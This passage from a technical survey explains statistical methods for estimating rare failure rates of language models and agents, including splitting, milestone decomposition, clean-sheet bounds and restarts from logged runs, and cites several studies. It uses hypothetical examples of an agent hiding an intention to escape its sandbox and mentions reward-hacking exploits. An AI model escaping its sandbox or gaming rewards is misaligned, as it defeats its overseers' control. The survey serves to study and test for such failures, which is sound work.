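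The method depends on the straight line continuing into a range where nobody has measured it. We have some reason to expect this for a single yes-or-no token, because averaging logits makes the log-odds linear in $\alpha$, and the log-odds nearly equal the log-probability for rare events. For a long trace with several routes to failure, the straight line is only an empirical pattern.

Suppose a failure-prone version of the cleanup agent deletes the wrong table in 30% of runs because it ignores an explicit warning. The original agent does this once in a million runs. Both versions also fail 0.3% of the time because of a shortcut plan. At the settings where failures are easy to count, nearly all of them come from ignored warnings, and the rate falls steeply as $\alpha$ rises. With 100 runs at each setting, the tester would probably stop seeing failures before the shortcut's 0.3% became noticeable.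 Extending the line to the original agent would then give a failure rate of about two in a million, more than a thousand times too low.

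## Copying the partial runs that look closest to failure

Splitting uses only the original model, whereas importance sampling and logit path extrapolation both need a second model that fails more often. The tester pauses a batch of runs partway through, copies those that look likely to fail, drops some of the others, and adjusts the statistical weights to compensate. More of the computing time then goes to runs that might fail.

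### The weighted ensemble algorithm

Huber and Kim devised a version of splitting called the weighted ensemble in 1996, to simulate how proteins bind to each other. Liu and colleagues adapted it to language models. It works as follows:

1. Start $N$ runs from the same prompt and give each a weight of $1/N$.
2. Extend every run with the original model up to the next checkpoint, for example after a fixed number of tokens. The weights stay the same.
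3. Sort the partial runs into groups, using some signal of how likely each is to fail.
4. Decide how many copies each occupied group gets. Every group needs at least one, and the total must be $N$. Liu and colleagues give all groups about the same number.
5. Fill each group's places by drawing from its members at random, with replacement, with chances proportional to their weights. Divide the group's total weight equally among the copies.
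6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the last stretch, where the runs finish without further copying. Then add up the weights of the runs that the judge marks as failures.

Suppose a tester starts four runs of the cleanup agent, each with a weight of 0.25, and pauses each run once it has a plan. Runs A, B and C have careful plans, and run D's plan takes a shortcut. The careful group and the shortcut group each get two places.

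| Partial run | Group | Weight before | Copies drawn | Weight of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Careful | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 |
| B | Careful | 0.25 | 0 | – |
| C | Careful | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 |
| D | Shortcut | 0.25 | 2 | 0.125 |

The weights still add up to one. The model continues all four runs with fresh randomness, so the two copies of D can end differently. If one copy deletes the wrong table and no other run fails, the estimate is 0.125. With two copies, the chance of seeing at least one failure after this shortcut is 51%, compared with 30% for a single continuation.

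An estimate of 0.125 is about 40 times too high, because only 4% of batches of four contain a shortcut. The other 96% nearly always give an estimate of zero. Copying cannot produce a shortcut that no run has planned, so in practice $N$ has to be in the hundreds or thousands.

The weights come only from this bookkeeping, so the tester doesn't need token probabilities. The method also avoids using a product of ratios, which would become more erratic as the trace gets longer. However, the tester must be able to restart the model from a partial output.

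### Why any grouping gives the right average

The prefix failure probability $g$ is the chance that a run which has reached a given point will end in failure. The sum of every run's weight times its $g$ equals the marginal failure probability $p$ at the start and the estimate at the end. Liu and colleagues prove that neither extending nor copying runs changes this sum on average.

Extending leaves it unchanged because $g$ at any point is the average of $g$ over the model's own continuations. For copying, take a run of weight $w$ in a group with total weight $W_b$ and $n_b$ places. The run fills each place with probability $w/W_b$, and each copy weighs $W_b/n_b$, so the expected weight of its copies is

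$$n_b\cdot\frac{w}{W_b}\cdot\frac{W_b}{n_b}=w.$$

The grouping rule does not appear in this equation, so the estimate remains unbiased even if a tester groups by a bad signal or changes the signal halfway through. This holds as long as the rule uses only what has already happened in the runs and every group that contains runs keeps at least one of them.

Copies share part of their history, so their outcomes are not independent. Fifty failures may all come from copies of one partial run, in which case binomial formulas would greatly understate the error. A tester can instead estimate the error by repeating the whole procedure several times and looking at how much the results differ.

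### How much copying can gain

A bad grouping affects the variance. For large $N$, Liu and colleagues show that

$$N\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)\approx U_0+\sum_{k}\sum_{b}\frac{\pi_{k,b}^2}{\alpha_{k,b}}\,H_{k,b}.$$

Here $U_0$ is the variance of $g$ between runs at the first checkpoint. For group $b$ at checkpoint $k$, $\pi_{k,b}$ is the share of the original model's runs in the group, and $\alpha_{k,b}$ is the share of copies the group receives. $H_{k,b}$ measures how much the runs in the group will differ in $g$ at the next checkpoint. For counting, the right-hand side is $p(1-p)$.

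When the cleanup agent is paused after planning, perfect grouping and equal shares give a variance of 0.00089 + 0.00024 = 0.00113, compared with 0.00309 for counting. Reaching an error of 10% therefore takes about 11,750 runs instead of 32,168. The first term is the variance that remains when the deletion command is scored exactly. Copying cannot reduce it, because it comes from chance variation in how many shortcuts appear before the pause.

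Splitting does better when a failure develops in stages. Suppose that one run in ten skips the documentation and one in ten of those then plans the shortcut, while runs that read the documentation never plan it. The overall failure rate is the same as before. If the tester pauses and copies runs after each stage, reaching 10% accuracy takes about 5,000 runs, while counting takes 6.4 times as many.

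If the signal is unrelated to failure, copying can make the estimate worse. Suppose it puts 99% of runs in one group and 1% in another, and both groups are equally likely to fail. Giving each group an equal share of the copies sends half of them to the 1%, which nearly doubles that checkpoint's contribution to the variance. Liu and colleagues show that doubling the number of groups under equal shares helps only if it cuts the weighted differences within groups, $\sum_b\pi_{k,b}^2H_{k,b}$, by more than half.

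### What to group by

The ideal signal is the prefix failure probability $g$, because if every run in a group has the same $g$, it doesn't matter which ones the tester copies. But $g$ is as hard to compute as the failure rate the tester is trying to estimate. A substitute doesn't have to give accurate probabilities, as long as it groups runs with similar $g$.

One substitute is the judge's harm score for the partial text. It is easy to obtain and requires no access to the model's weights. However, it measures harm already in the text, and a reply that will turn harmful often begins like any other.

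The model's internal activations may indicate how a text will continue before the words do. Liu and colleagues group partial texts with similar activations using k-means, a standard clustering method that doesn't require training a classifier. Their hybrid method uses activations at the early checkpoints and the harm score at the later ones.

They tested these signals on the story generator TinyStories-33M, with an opening in which a girl finds a huge old cabinet. The failure was a toxic continuation. They estimated its reference probability as 1.24 × 10<sup>−5</sup> from 1,048,576 ordinary samples. Each repetition of the method used 14,336 samples. The gain is the variance of counting divided by the variance of splitting, so a value below one means counting is better.

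| Grouping signal | Average estimate | Repetitions that gave zero | Final texts that were toxic | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 activations averaged over all tokens, then harm score | 1.29 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 2.9% | 76.7% | 2.16 |
| Layer 3 and final-layer activations at the latest token, then harm score | 1.25 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 5.9% | 53.8% | 2.02 |
| Layer 3 activations at the latest token, then harm score | 1.19 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 8.8% | 54.0% | 1.01 |
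| Harm score throughout | 1.86 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 5.9% | 97.3% | 0.38 |
| Random groups | 2.14 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 91.2% | 0.1% | 0.18 |

Counting toxic texts among 14,336 ordinary samples would give an estimate of zero 84% of the time. Copying by harm score almost never gave zero, and nearly every final text was toxic, but its estimates varied more than those from counting. This method probably made most of its copies from texts that already looked toxic, leaving a few heavily weighted texts to represent the rest. When one of those few turned toxic late, the estimate jumped.

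The gain of 2.16 is modest and uncertain. The reference probability corresponds to only 13 toxic texts, so it has a relative error of about 28%, and the gain is calculated from it. Liu and colleagues also selected these groupings from a larger set, which tends to flatter the best one. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation of a single estimate was 2.0 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, larger than the probability itself. The averages in the table look accurate because they combine many repetitions. (The paper gives 40, although the percentages of zeros fit 34.)

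In real use there is no reference to show which grouping works. Liu and colleagues compare signals by estimating each checkpoint's variance contribution from a run's own descendants, which needs no reference. But this check doesn't work when a run finds no failures. It gave random grouping a contribution of zero, the best possible value, presumably because most of those runs never produced a toxic story.

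### Results on a larger model

Liu and colleagues also estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B gives harmful replies to StrongREJECT requests. They ran each method five times with a budget of 1,024 samples, and took the reference rates from 10,000 ordinary samples. The table includes Angell and colleagues' method, which samples from a less safe version of the model. The last column gives the standard error of counting with 1,024 samples, calculated from the binomial formula.

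| Category | Reference | Activations, then harm score | Harm score throughout | Less safe model | Standard error of counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23 ± 0.52% | 1.77 ± 0.41% | 1.79 ± 0.63% | 0.50 points |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19 ± 0.76% | 2.06 ± 1.18% | 2.13 ± 0.72% | 0.60 points |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31 ± 0.07% | 0.40 ± 0.15% | 0.57 ± 0.13% | 0.16 points |

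The hybrid grouping came closest to the reference in every category. If the ± figures are standard deviations between repetitions, it was no more precise than counting in the first two categories but more than twice as precise in the third, where failures are rarest. Five repetitions are too few to measure the difference in precision well.

Copying also did little to make failures more frequent. With the hybrid grouping, 2.9%, 2.3% and 0.6% of the final replies were harmful, compared with 2.59%, 3.79% and 0.25% of ordinary replies. On the story model, the best grouping had raised the share from about one in 80,000 to 77%. Either the larger model's activations were a weaker signal, or 1,024 samples were too few for the method. These failures are common enough to count directly in ordinary samples, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the method would perform on failures with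 a probability of one in a million.

Splitting has a practical advantage when the definition of failure changes, as it may several times while an investigator learns what went wrong in an incident. All the final texts come from the original model, so a tester can apply a new rule to the same weighted texts and still get an unbiased estimate. In another story experiment, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made failures 6.6 times as common. The estimate from layer 4 activations was within 2% of the new reference, while the less-safe-model method, tuned to the old threshold, gave an estimate 58% too low.

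### Splitting on activations and on finished replies

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies splitting in the setting Wu and Hilton studied, where only the input is random and the failure is a single target token. The method collects the final-layer activations from random inputs, discards those furthest from producing the target token, copies the rest, and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survive each round.

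Copies of an activation would stay identical, unlike copies of a sampled run, which diverge on their own, so the method makes a small random change to each copy. A probability distribution fitted to ordinary activations guides these changes, and errors in that distribution bias the estimate.

The paper also proposes a way to score estimates that treats errors in the two directions differently. If $q$ is the true probability and $\hat q$ the estimate, the penalty is

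$$B(q\mid\hat q)=\int_q^{\hat q}(t-q)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, which is common for rare events. $\alpha$ controls how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, an estimate ten times too low gets the same penalty as one ten times too high at $\alpha=1.5$. At $\alpha=2$, the low estimate's penalty is 4.8 times as large.

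Which method did best depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized relative to overestimates. When the penalties were roughly equal, activation splitting beat the strongest earlier method on one- and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on two-layer models. The earlier method, which extrapolates from activations, tends to overestimate failure rates, so it could win when underestimates were penalized much more. A developer deciding whether to release a model may prefer an estimator that errs on the high side.

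*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to finished chat replies. It uses the hidden states of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model trained to judge safety, to measure how close each reply is to harmful ones. At each level it keeps about the closest 10% of replies and generates new ones above that threshold. It then multiplies the shares kept at each level to estimate how often a reply passes the last threshold. That threshold only approximates "harmful", so the estimate needs a correction. If 2% of replies pass the threshold, half of those are harmful, and the threshold catches 80% of all harmful replies, the corrected rate is 0.02 × 0.5/0.8 = 1.25%.

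SCARCE's estimates differed from the reference probabilities by 2.6% on average, but the references were uncertain by 27.9%, so the experiment cannot confirm an accuracy of 2.6%. Automated attacks on Llama-3.1-8B also succeeded 5–25% of the time, and the failures became rare only when the researchers multiplied this rate by an assumed share of attackers among users, as low as one in 1,000.

The correction seems to account for much of the agreement. On a second type of attack, the error was about 42% with the old correction and 2.93% after the researchers refitted it to labeled examples of the new attack. A tester who has never seen a failure would have no such examples. The method also scores whole replies, so it doesn't show whether a half-finished run can be recognized as dangerous.

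### Copying an agent along with its environment

To copy an agent's partial run, the tester has to copy more than the conversation. López (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, a paper on wireless networks, states that splitting requires a simulator that can resume from a stored state with fresh randomness. An agent's stored state includes its files, installed packages, running processes and open database sessions. If the tester copies only the text, the agent may, for example, rely on a backup that it made in the original run but that does not exist in the new environment.

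Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *SPROUT* that copying partial runs is feasible for long coding tasks. SPROUT runs each attempt in a small virtual machine and saves the entire disk and the matching conversation after every turn. Each save stores only what changed, and each copy writes to its own layer, so copies don't affect one another. SPROUT runs every command to completion and forbids background processes so that it doesn't have to save the contents of memory too. A tester who adopts this rule can't observe failures that involve a background process, such as a cleanup job that keeps running after the agent has moved on.

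SPROUT saves between turns because a state halfway through a series of tool calls has no matching conversation. A tester could still copy a run partway through a reasoning trace. The disk stays the same while the model is only writing text, as long as nothing else is changing the environment, so all copies can start from the last save.

SPROUT is meant to find successful attempts for training. Its success rates don't estimate how often the agent would succeed alone, because SPROUT uses feedback from the task's tests to pick the restart point and writes the first new turn for the agent. On one coding benchmark, this raised the share of tasks solved by GPT-5.6 Luna from 42.5% to 85.8%. Without the written turn, the share was 49.6%. A tester could use the same saved states to get an unbiased failure estimate, but would have to leave out the hints, let the original model continue, and keep track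 of the weights.

A tester can't copy outside services such as a live payment system or a website, or the person who received the agent's email. If copies of a run share one live database, they can interfere with each other, so they are no longer valid continuations of the same state. The tester can replace the service with a simulator that can be copied, but the estimate then applies to the simulator. The tester can also stop copying before the first contact with the service and let each run finish once. This keeps the estimate valid if the runs don't interfere with each other, but gives up any gain from copying at later checkpoints.

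When the environment can be copied, splitting can take advantage of rare events in it. If one query in a hundred times out and the cleanup agent then starts guessing, the tester can copy the runs in which this has just happened. The tester doesn't need to know the probability of a timeout or cause one artificially, but enough runs must first reach a timeout by chance. Each copy also needs its own random draws for later timeouts, or all the copies will get the same ones.

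The experiments on activation splitting and SCARCE, like those by Liu and colleagues, don't include a reasoning model or an agent with tools. SPROUT copies real agents but doesn't estimate probabilities.

### Failures that give no warning

Splitting helps only if some runs are already closer to failure than others at some stage. Suppose every run of an agent has the same 0.31% chance of choosing the wrong table in its last command, whatever happened before. Then no signal can show which runs are more likely to fail. If the tester still sorts them into ten groups and gives each group an equal share of the runs, and one group holds 99% of the probability weight, the estimate's variance is about 9.8 times what it would be from counting failures in ordinary runs.

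In other cases the partial run contains a warning that the signal doesn't detect. A careful plan that names the wrong table makes the deletion likely, so the prefix failure probability is high. Its harm score would not be unusually high, because the text reads like any other careful plan. EleutherAI's reward-hacking experiment suggests that this can be common, since most exploits early in training followed reasoning without any suspicious words. Grouping by such words would have taken copies away from the runs that caused most of the failures.

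Activations might reveal an error that the text does not, but the evidence from reasoning models is limited. Chan and colleagues' classifier, for example, was more accurate with the complete reasoning than with none of it. If a signal becomes useful only near the end of a trace, the tester will have used most of the computing time before knowing which runs to copy.

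## Estimating each stage separately and multiplying

Splitting needs a signal that shows which unfinished runs are dangerous. For some failures, a tester can instead list the steps in advance. For example, an agent that sets up a Bitcoin wallet has to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address, in that order. The whole sequence may be too rare to observe, but each step may be fairly likely once the agent has completed the one before. The tester can then estimate each step's conditional probability from a small number of runs and multiply the results.

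Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024), of Google DeepMind, introduced this milestone method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* to estimate how likely a model was to complete tasks such as setting up its own infrastructure or acquiring resources. The paper and later studies of the method count completing such a task as a success, but for a developer deciding whether to release the model, it is the failure event.

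### How the method works

1. Divide the task into $k$ milestones that the agent has to pass in a fixed order.
2. For each milestone, put the agent in a state where all the earlier ones are already complete.
3. Run the agent from that state $N$ times and record the share of runs that pass the next milestone.
4. Multiply the $k$ shares.

If $M_i$ means that the agent passes milestone $i$, the method relies on the equation

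$$p=P(M_1)\prod_{i=1}^{k-1}P(M_{i+1}\mid M_1,\dots,M_i).$$

The equation assumes that the agent can complete the task only by passing every milestone in order, but not that the stages are independent. Each factor has to be an average over the states the agent would actually be in after passing the earlier milestones.

Phuong and colleagues prepared the starting states from a solution written by a person. A tester can instead save the states of runs that passed the previous milestone and draw from those at random. This second method is a form of splitting in which the tester copies runs only at milestones.

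### The gain in precision

Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each with a probability of 1/20, so it completes the task once in 400 runs. A batch of 100 full runs has a 78% chance of containing no completion. With 100 runs at each milestone, there is only a 1.2% chance that either stage has no passes. If the two estimates are independent, the variance of their product is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_1\hat p_2)=\prod_{i=1}^{2}\left(p_i^2+\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{N}\right)-p_1^2p_2^2=2.60\times10^{-6}.$$

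For 100 full runs the variance is 2.49 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, about 9.6 times as much.

This comparison assumes that 100 runs of each half take as much computing time as 100 full runs. The assumption is reasonable if an agent that misses the first milestone keeps trying until it runs out of steps. If the tester can stop such runs immediately, 100 full runs contain only about 105 half-runs, and the gain for equal computing time is about five.

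Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, prove that $N$ runs per milestone never give a higher variance than $N$ full runs. (Their formula leaves out some small terms, but the result also holds for the exact variance.)

In the staged version of the cleanup agent, the pass rates are 0.1 for skipping the documentation, 0.1 for planning the shortcut and 0.3 for deleting the wrong table. Estimating their product to within 10% takes about 2,040 runs of each stage, or roughly 6,100 short runs in total. Counting failures directly takes about 33,000 full runs to reach the same precision.

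### A test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues also ran the main test of the method, published in September 2024. They chose ten tasks with two to eight milestones each, such as debugging a program and using its output in a calculation, or following puzzles from folder to folder. They ran GPT-4o on six of the tasks and GPT-3.5-turbo on the other four. The agent had to submit an intermediate answer at each milestone, which allowed automatic grading. They did 100 full runs of each task and 100 runs per milestone, starting the later stages from states the agent had reached itself.

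The researchers graded the full runs in two ways. Under the stricter rule, a run counted only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order. Under the other rule, only the final answer had to be correct, which is closer to how we would judge a real failure.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper end of its interval | Full runs, every milestone required | Full runs, final answer only |
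|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a script twice | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Marathon pace | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
| Fibonacci calculation | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| Debug a program | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% |
| Scavenger hunt | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Freon volume | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
| Collatz sequence | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% |
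| Food sales | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| Repeated doubling | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

The 97.5% interval missed the counted rate for only one task when every milestone was required, but for seven of the ten when only the final answer mattered. All seven of those estimates were too low. Each counted rate comes from 100 runs and is itself uncertain, so chance could explain the small gaps for the marathon and Collatz tasks. The gaps for the scavenger hunt, freon and food sales tasks are much too large to be due to chance.

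The experiment provides little direct evidence about rare failures, because nine of the ten tasks had completion rates of at least 25%. The exception, modifying a script twice, had the largest relative error. Its estimate was 30 times lower than the counted rate, but that rate is based on only three completions.

### Routes that the milestones leave out

The estimates were too low because the agents could reach the right answer without passing every milestone in order. The method measures only the probability of succeeding by the tester's chosen route and leaves out every other route.

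An agent can sometimes complete the steps in a different order. Højmark and colleagues give the examples of a crossword and a large program with several bugs, where an agent can start almost anywhere. An agent can also skip a step. One intermediate answer in their tasks had only 12 possible values, so an agent that had missed the earlier milestones could still guess it one time in 12. Other runs took an unexpected route, such as calculating in marathons per hour when the milestone was in kilometers per hour. An agent can also work out an intermediate answer but not submit it, in which case the grader doesn't record the milestone as passed.

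These tasks were chosen because each step depended on the one before, so the method should do worse on open-ended tasks. In Phuong and colleagues' own product-building task, the agent could install a web framework before or after signing up for a data service, but the milestones fixed the order. The wallet task suits the method better because it is hard to think of another order for its steps.

For the cleanup agent, the three-stage product is only 3% below the true rate, because the milestones happen to describe the route most failures take. In EleutherAI's reward-hacking experiment, a milestone such as "the reasoning mentions an exploit" would have missed three out of four exploits at one point early in training, so the estimate would have been about a quarter of the true rate.

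A tester also can't assume that milestones chosen for one model will suit the next. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, recorded checkpoints in hacking tasks, including one where the agent had to find a piece of information and use it later. Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed because it never found the information. In 92 versions of the task, it found the information in 95.4% of runs when given a hint about which services used which protocol, compared with 65.5% when given an irrelevant message of the same length. The same hint lowered that share for the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, and finding the information no longer reliably predicted whether that model would complete the task.

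### Prepared and self-reached states

The choice of starting state can greatly change a stage's pass rate. In the script task, only seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone, and all seven solutions were poor. Starting the second stage from these solutions gave an estimate of 0.1% for the whole task. The estimate rose to 4.3% when the researchers started the second stage from a solution written by a person, so that stage's pass rate must have risen from about 1% to more than half.

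We can't tell from the full runs which estimate was closer, because only one in 100 passed every milestone. The better solution probably made the second stage too easy, since the agent hardly ever produced one that good itself. But seven saved states are also a poor sample of what the agent might produce, and the usual interval doesn't account for this.

A prepared state also gives the agent a cleaner history than it would normally have. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how errors in the history affect later turns by having models look up numbers and keep a running total. They replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurately the models updated the total at turn 100, even though the scoring did not penalize them for starting from a wrong total. Larger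 models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected.

Real agents show a similar pattern. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of this difference may arise because failed edits are more common on hard tasks. Sinha and colleagues' experiment avoids that problem because they inserted the errors themselves. Their result for reasoning models is only partly reassuring, because an agent's earlier mistakes can also remain in its files and databases.

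For a dangerous task, a clean start therefore tends to make the estimate too high. But the estimate can be too low if the prepared work uses tools or a style that the agent would not have chosen. Starting from states the agent reached itself avoids both biases, but this is possible only if some runs pass the previous milestone.

### Expert help when no run gets through

If the agent never passes a stage, Phuong and colleagues have a person help it. In their expert best-of-N method, the model generates $N$ possible next messages at every step, and the tester sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. An expert picks the first one that seems to make progress, and the agent continues from there. If the expert picks number $i_j$ on the list at step $j$, the estimated probability of completing the task alone is

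$$\hat p=\prod_j\frac{1}{i_j(i_j+1)}.$$

The formula comes from treating the expert's choice as information. Picking number $i$ costs $\log_2(i(i+1))$ bits, and each bit halves the estimate. (If this method fails too, Phuong and colleagues fall back on the model's probability of writing one human solution.)

Højmark and colleagues point out that this is importance sampling with the wrong weight. The expert-guided agent is the proposal. If almost every message makes progress, the expert changes almost nothing, so the weight for that step should be close to one. But the formula never gives more than 1/2, even when the expert picks the first message on the list.

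In the repeated doubling task, the agent only had to submit 1, then 2, then 4, and so on through eight milestones, and it succeeded in 96% of full runs. The expert method estimated 0.4%, which is what eight factors of 1/2 give. For the freon task it estimated 0.2%, and the counted rate was 91%. The estimates were too low for all ten tasks and had little relation to the real rates, although there were only three expert-guided runs per task.

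Rescaling the results would not help. Adding a trivial step, such as printing "hello world" at the end, hardly changes the chance of completing a task but halves the estimate. Adding enough such steps to an easy task gives it the same estimate as a hard one, so no conversion could give the right rate for both.

A better weight would be the share of generated messages that make progress. If 4 of 16 do, the step contributes a factor of 1/4. This still assumes that a run could never recover from the other 12 messages, and that the message the expert picks is no better a starting point than the other three that make progress.

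### When one hidden cause decides every stage

The stages of a run often succeed or fail together, so multiplying their separate success rates can give the wrong rate for the whole run. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a two-step agent whose result depends on one coin toss. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, each step succeeds half the time. Multiplying gives 1/4, but the agent completes both steps half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the product is still 1/4, but the agent never completes both.

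Multiplying is correct if the second step's success rate is measured only on runs that passed the first step, rather than on all runs. That rate is 1 in the first coin example and 0 in the second, which gives the correct products of 1/2 and 0.

Lin and colleagues measured the size of this mistake for Qwen3.5-9B in 134 simulated household tasks, using a planning program to judge each step. Multiplying the overall success rates for the first 20 steps gave 49.0%, but the agent got all 20 right in 62.2% of runs. For 50 steps, the product was 13.9%, but the agent got all 50 right in 27.4% of runs. The products were too low because successful steps tended to occur in the same runs.

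A tester who uses prepared starting states can make this mistake without noticing. Suppose an agent forms a hidden intention to escape from its sandbox in a share $r$ of runs, and passes every stage when it has the intention and none when it doesn't. A new run from the second milestone starts without the earlier reasoning, so the agent again forms the intention with probability $r$. The tester measures a pass rate of $r$ at both stages and estimates that the agent completes both with probability $r^2$. In real use, every agent that passes the first stage already has the intention, so the actual probability is $r$. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses a hidden variable of this kind to show why average pass rates are not enough.

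If $r$ is 0.01 and there are four stages, the estimate is 10<sup>−8</sup>, a million times too low. Dividing the same task into more stages makes the error larger, even though the agent hasn't changed.

Starting from states the agent reached itself avoids the error if the tester restores everything the agent would have kept in a real run. A note in a file, a message to another agent, or the reasoning trace may carry the intention forward. If the tester restores the files and the visible conversation but not a hidden trace, the agent has to reason again from the start and may lose the intention. If the agent discards its old reasoning after every step, the tester should leave it out too.

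### What a record without any passes shows

Sometimes no run passes any milestone. Phuong and colleagues ran Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra on a four-milestone task called "Implement paper". Each model had ten runs from the prepared state for each milestone, and every run missed its milestone. They reported an upper bound of less than one in 2,700 on the probability of completing the task in one full run. The bound is Bayesian and starts by treating all pass rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

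In use, an agent may try many times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call a record without passes a clean sheet, and they work out how many attempts it can cover. The answer depends on how much progress the agent loses when it misses a milestone. They consider three kinds of reset rule:

- A miss sends the agent back to the beginning, so it needs to pass all the milestones in a row.
- A miss sends the agent back to the last checkpoint, which may be several milestones earlier.
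- The agent keeps every milestone it has passed, so a miss costs only one attempt.

An attempt here means one try at one milestone. Let $B$ be the number of attempts, $k$ the number of milestones, and $p_i$ the pass rate at milestone $i$. If checkpoints divide the task into $a$ segments, then

$$P(\text{completion within }B\text{ attempts})\le\binom{B-k+a}{a}\prod_{i=1}^{k}p_i.$$

The first factor counts the possible timings of the passes. When every miss erases all progress, there is one segment, and the agent needs $k$ passes in a row. That streak can end at any attempt from $k$ to $B$, which gives $B-k+1$ possible timings. Each timing has a probability of at most $\prod p_i$, and adding these probabilities gives the bound. When the agent keeps all its progress, the $k$ passes can fall anywhere among the $B$ attempts, which gives a far larger number of timings, $\binom{B}{k}$.

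Seeing no passes in 40 attempts limits how high the pass rates are likely to be. If all four rates were equal to $\bar p$, the chance of 40 misses would be $(1-\bar p)^{40}$. Setting this to 2.5% gives $\bar p=0.0881$. Equal rates also give the largest product consistent with the record at this confidence level, which is 0.0881<sup>4</sup>, or about one in 16,600. This is a confidence bound, so it is not directly comparable with Phuong and colleagues' Bayesian figure. At this bound, the risk of completion stays at or below 1% if there are at most 166 possible timings.

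| What a miss erases | Possible timings in $B$ attempts | Attempts covered at a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| All progress | $B-3$ | 169 |
| Progress since the second milestone, or since the start | $\binom{B-2}{2}$ | 20 |
| Nothing | $\binom{B}{4}$ | 10 |

(The middle row applies the general formula to a case that the paper does not work out. In the last row the formula gives 9, and an exact calculation gives 10.)

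Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues extend the first limit from 169 to 185 attempts by using a computer to search all pass rates compatible with the record. The simple bound is slightly too conservative because it counts streaks that start in the middle of an earlier try.

The same 40 runs therefore cover either 185 attempts or ten. The number is close to 185 if the agent loses its files and memory after every failed attempt, and closer to ten if it keeps its accounts, servers and notes between attempts, as agents that work for days at a time usually do.

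Extra testing helps much less when the agent keeps its progress after a miss. With 40 runs per milestone instead of ten, the simple bound covers 37,061 attempts if a miss erases all progress, but the limit is only 37 attempts if it erases none. To cover a million attempts at a risk of 0.01%, the tester would need about 1,200 clean runs if a miss erases all progress and about 16 million if it erases none.

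All of these limits assume that in deployment, whatever has happened before, the agent is never more likely to pass the next milestone than it was from the prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say that the test runs do not check this. The assumption fails if the agent learns from its earlier misses, gets help from a user, or finds its own half-finished work easier to continue than someone else's. The bound also assumes that the agent does not skip milestones or take other routes, and these departures caused most of the trouble in Højmark and colleagues' test.

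A hidden intention also breaks the assumption. An agent that passes one milestone because of this intention will also pass the next, however low the average pass rate from a prepared state. If the intention determines the outcome of all four stages, the 40 misses show only that it is present in at most 8.8% of runs. The probability of completing the task in one full run could then be as high as 8.8% instead of one in 16,600. Forty full runs with no completions would have given the same bound without any assumptions about milestones.

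## Restarting from the logged steps of a real run

The milestone method requires the tester to guess in advance how a failure would happen. An investigator with the log of a failed run already knows one way the failure can happen. They can recreate the agent's situation at a logged step, let the agent continue from there many times, and count how often it fails. Doing this at several steps shows how the risk changed during the run.

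### Plotting the risk along a run

1. Pick a set of logged steps, such as every fifth one.
2. For each of them, rebuild the environment as it was after that step. Give the agent exactly the input it had then, including any earlier reasoning that was still in the input.
3. Let the agent continue $K$ times with fresh randomness. Use the same model version and settings, and allow only the steps and tokens that the original run had left.
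4. Have the judge apply the same rule to every continuation. The share that fails estimates $V(h_t)$, the prefix failure probability after step $t$.
5. Plot the estimates in order, and add restarts between steps where the curve changes sharply.

Suppose the cleanup agent planned the shortcut and then deleted the wrong table. The curve for this run starts at 0.0031, rises to 0.3 when the plan is finished, and reaches one when the command has run. With 100 restarts after the plan, about 30 fail, and the standard error is 4.6 percentage points. Measuring the first point to within 10% still takes 32,168 runs, because a restart from before the first token is the same as a fresh run, and fresh runs rarely fail.

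The 0.3 is the probability of failure once the agent has written this plan, about 97 times the marginal failure probability. A developer can't use it to estimate how many other users are at risk, because it doesn't measure how often the agent writes such plans.

### What a rise in the curve means

Over all fresh runs, the average of $V$ stays at 0.0031 from start to finish, because small falls in most runs balance large rises in a few. A failed run has to end at one, so its curve always rises somewhere, even if the failure was pure bad luck in the last command. The changes add up to a fixed total:

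$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[V(h_t)-V(h_{t-1})\bigr]=1-p.$$

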